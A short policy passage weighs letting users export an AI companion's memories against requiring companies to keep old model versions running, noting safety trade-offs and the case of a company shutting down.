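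Letting users export their companion's memories conflicts less with safety than requiring a company to keep an old version running, because the company could hand over the memories without keeping a faulty model in service. Someone could still use the file to recreate a harmful companion elsewhere, so the new service would need its own safeguards. Export would also help when a company fails and no longer has the money to meet such a requirement, provided users could get the file before the service closed.
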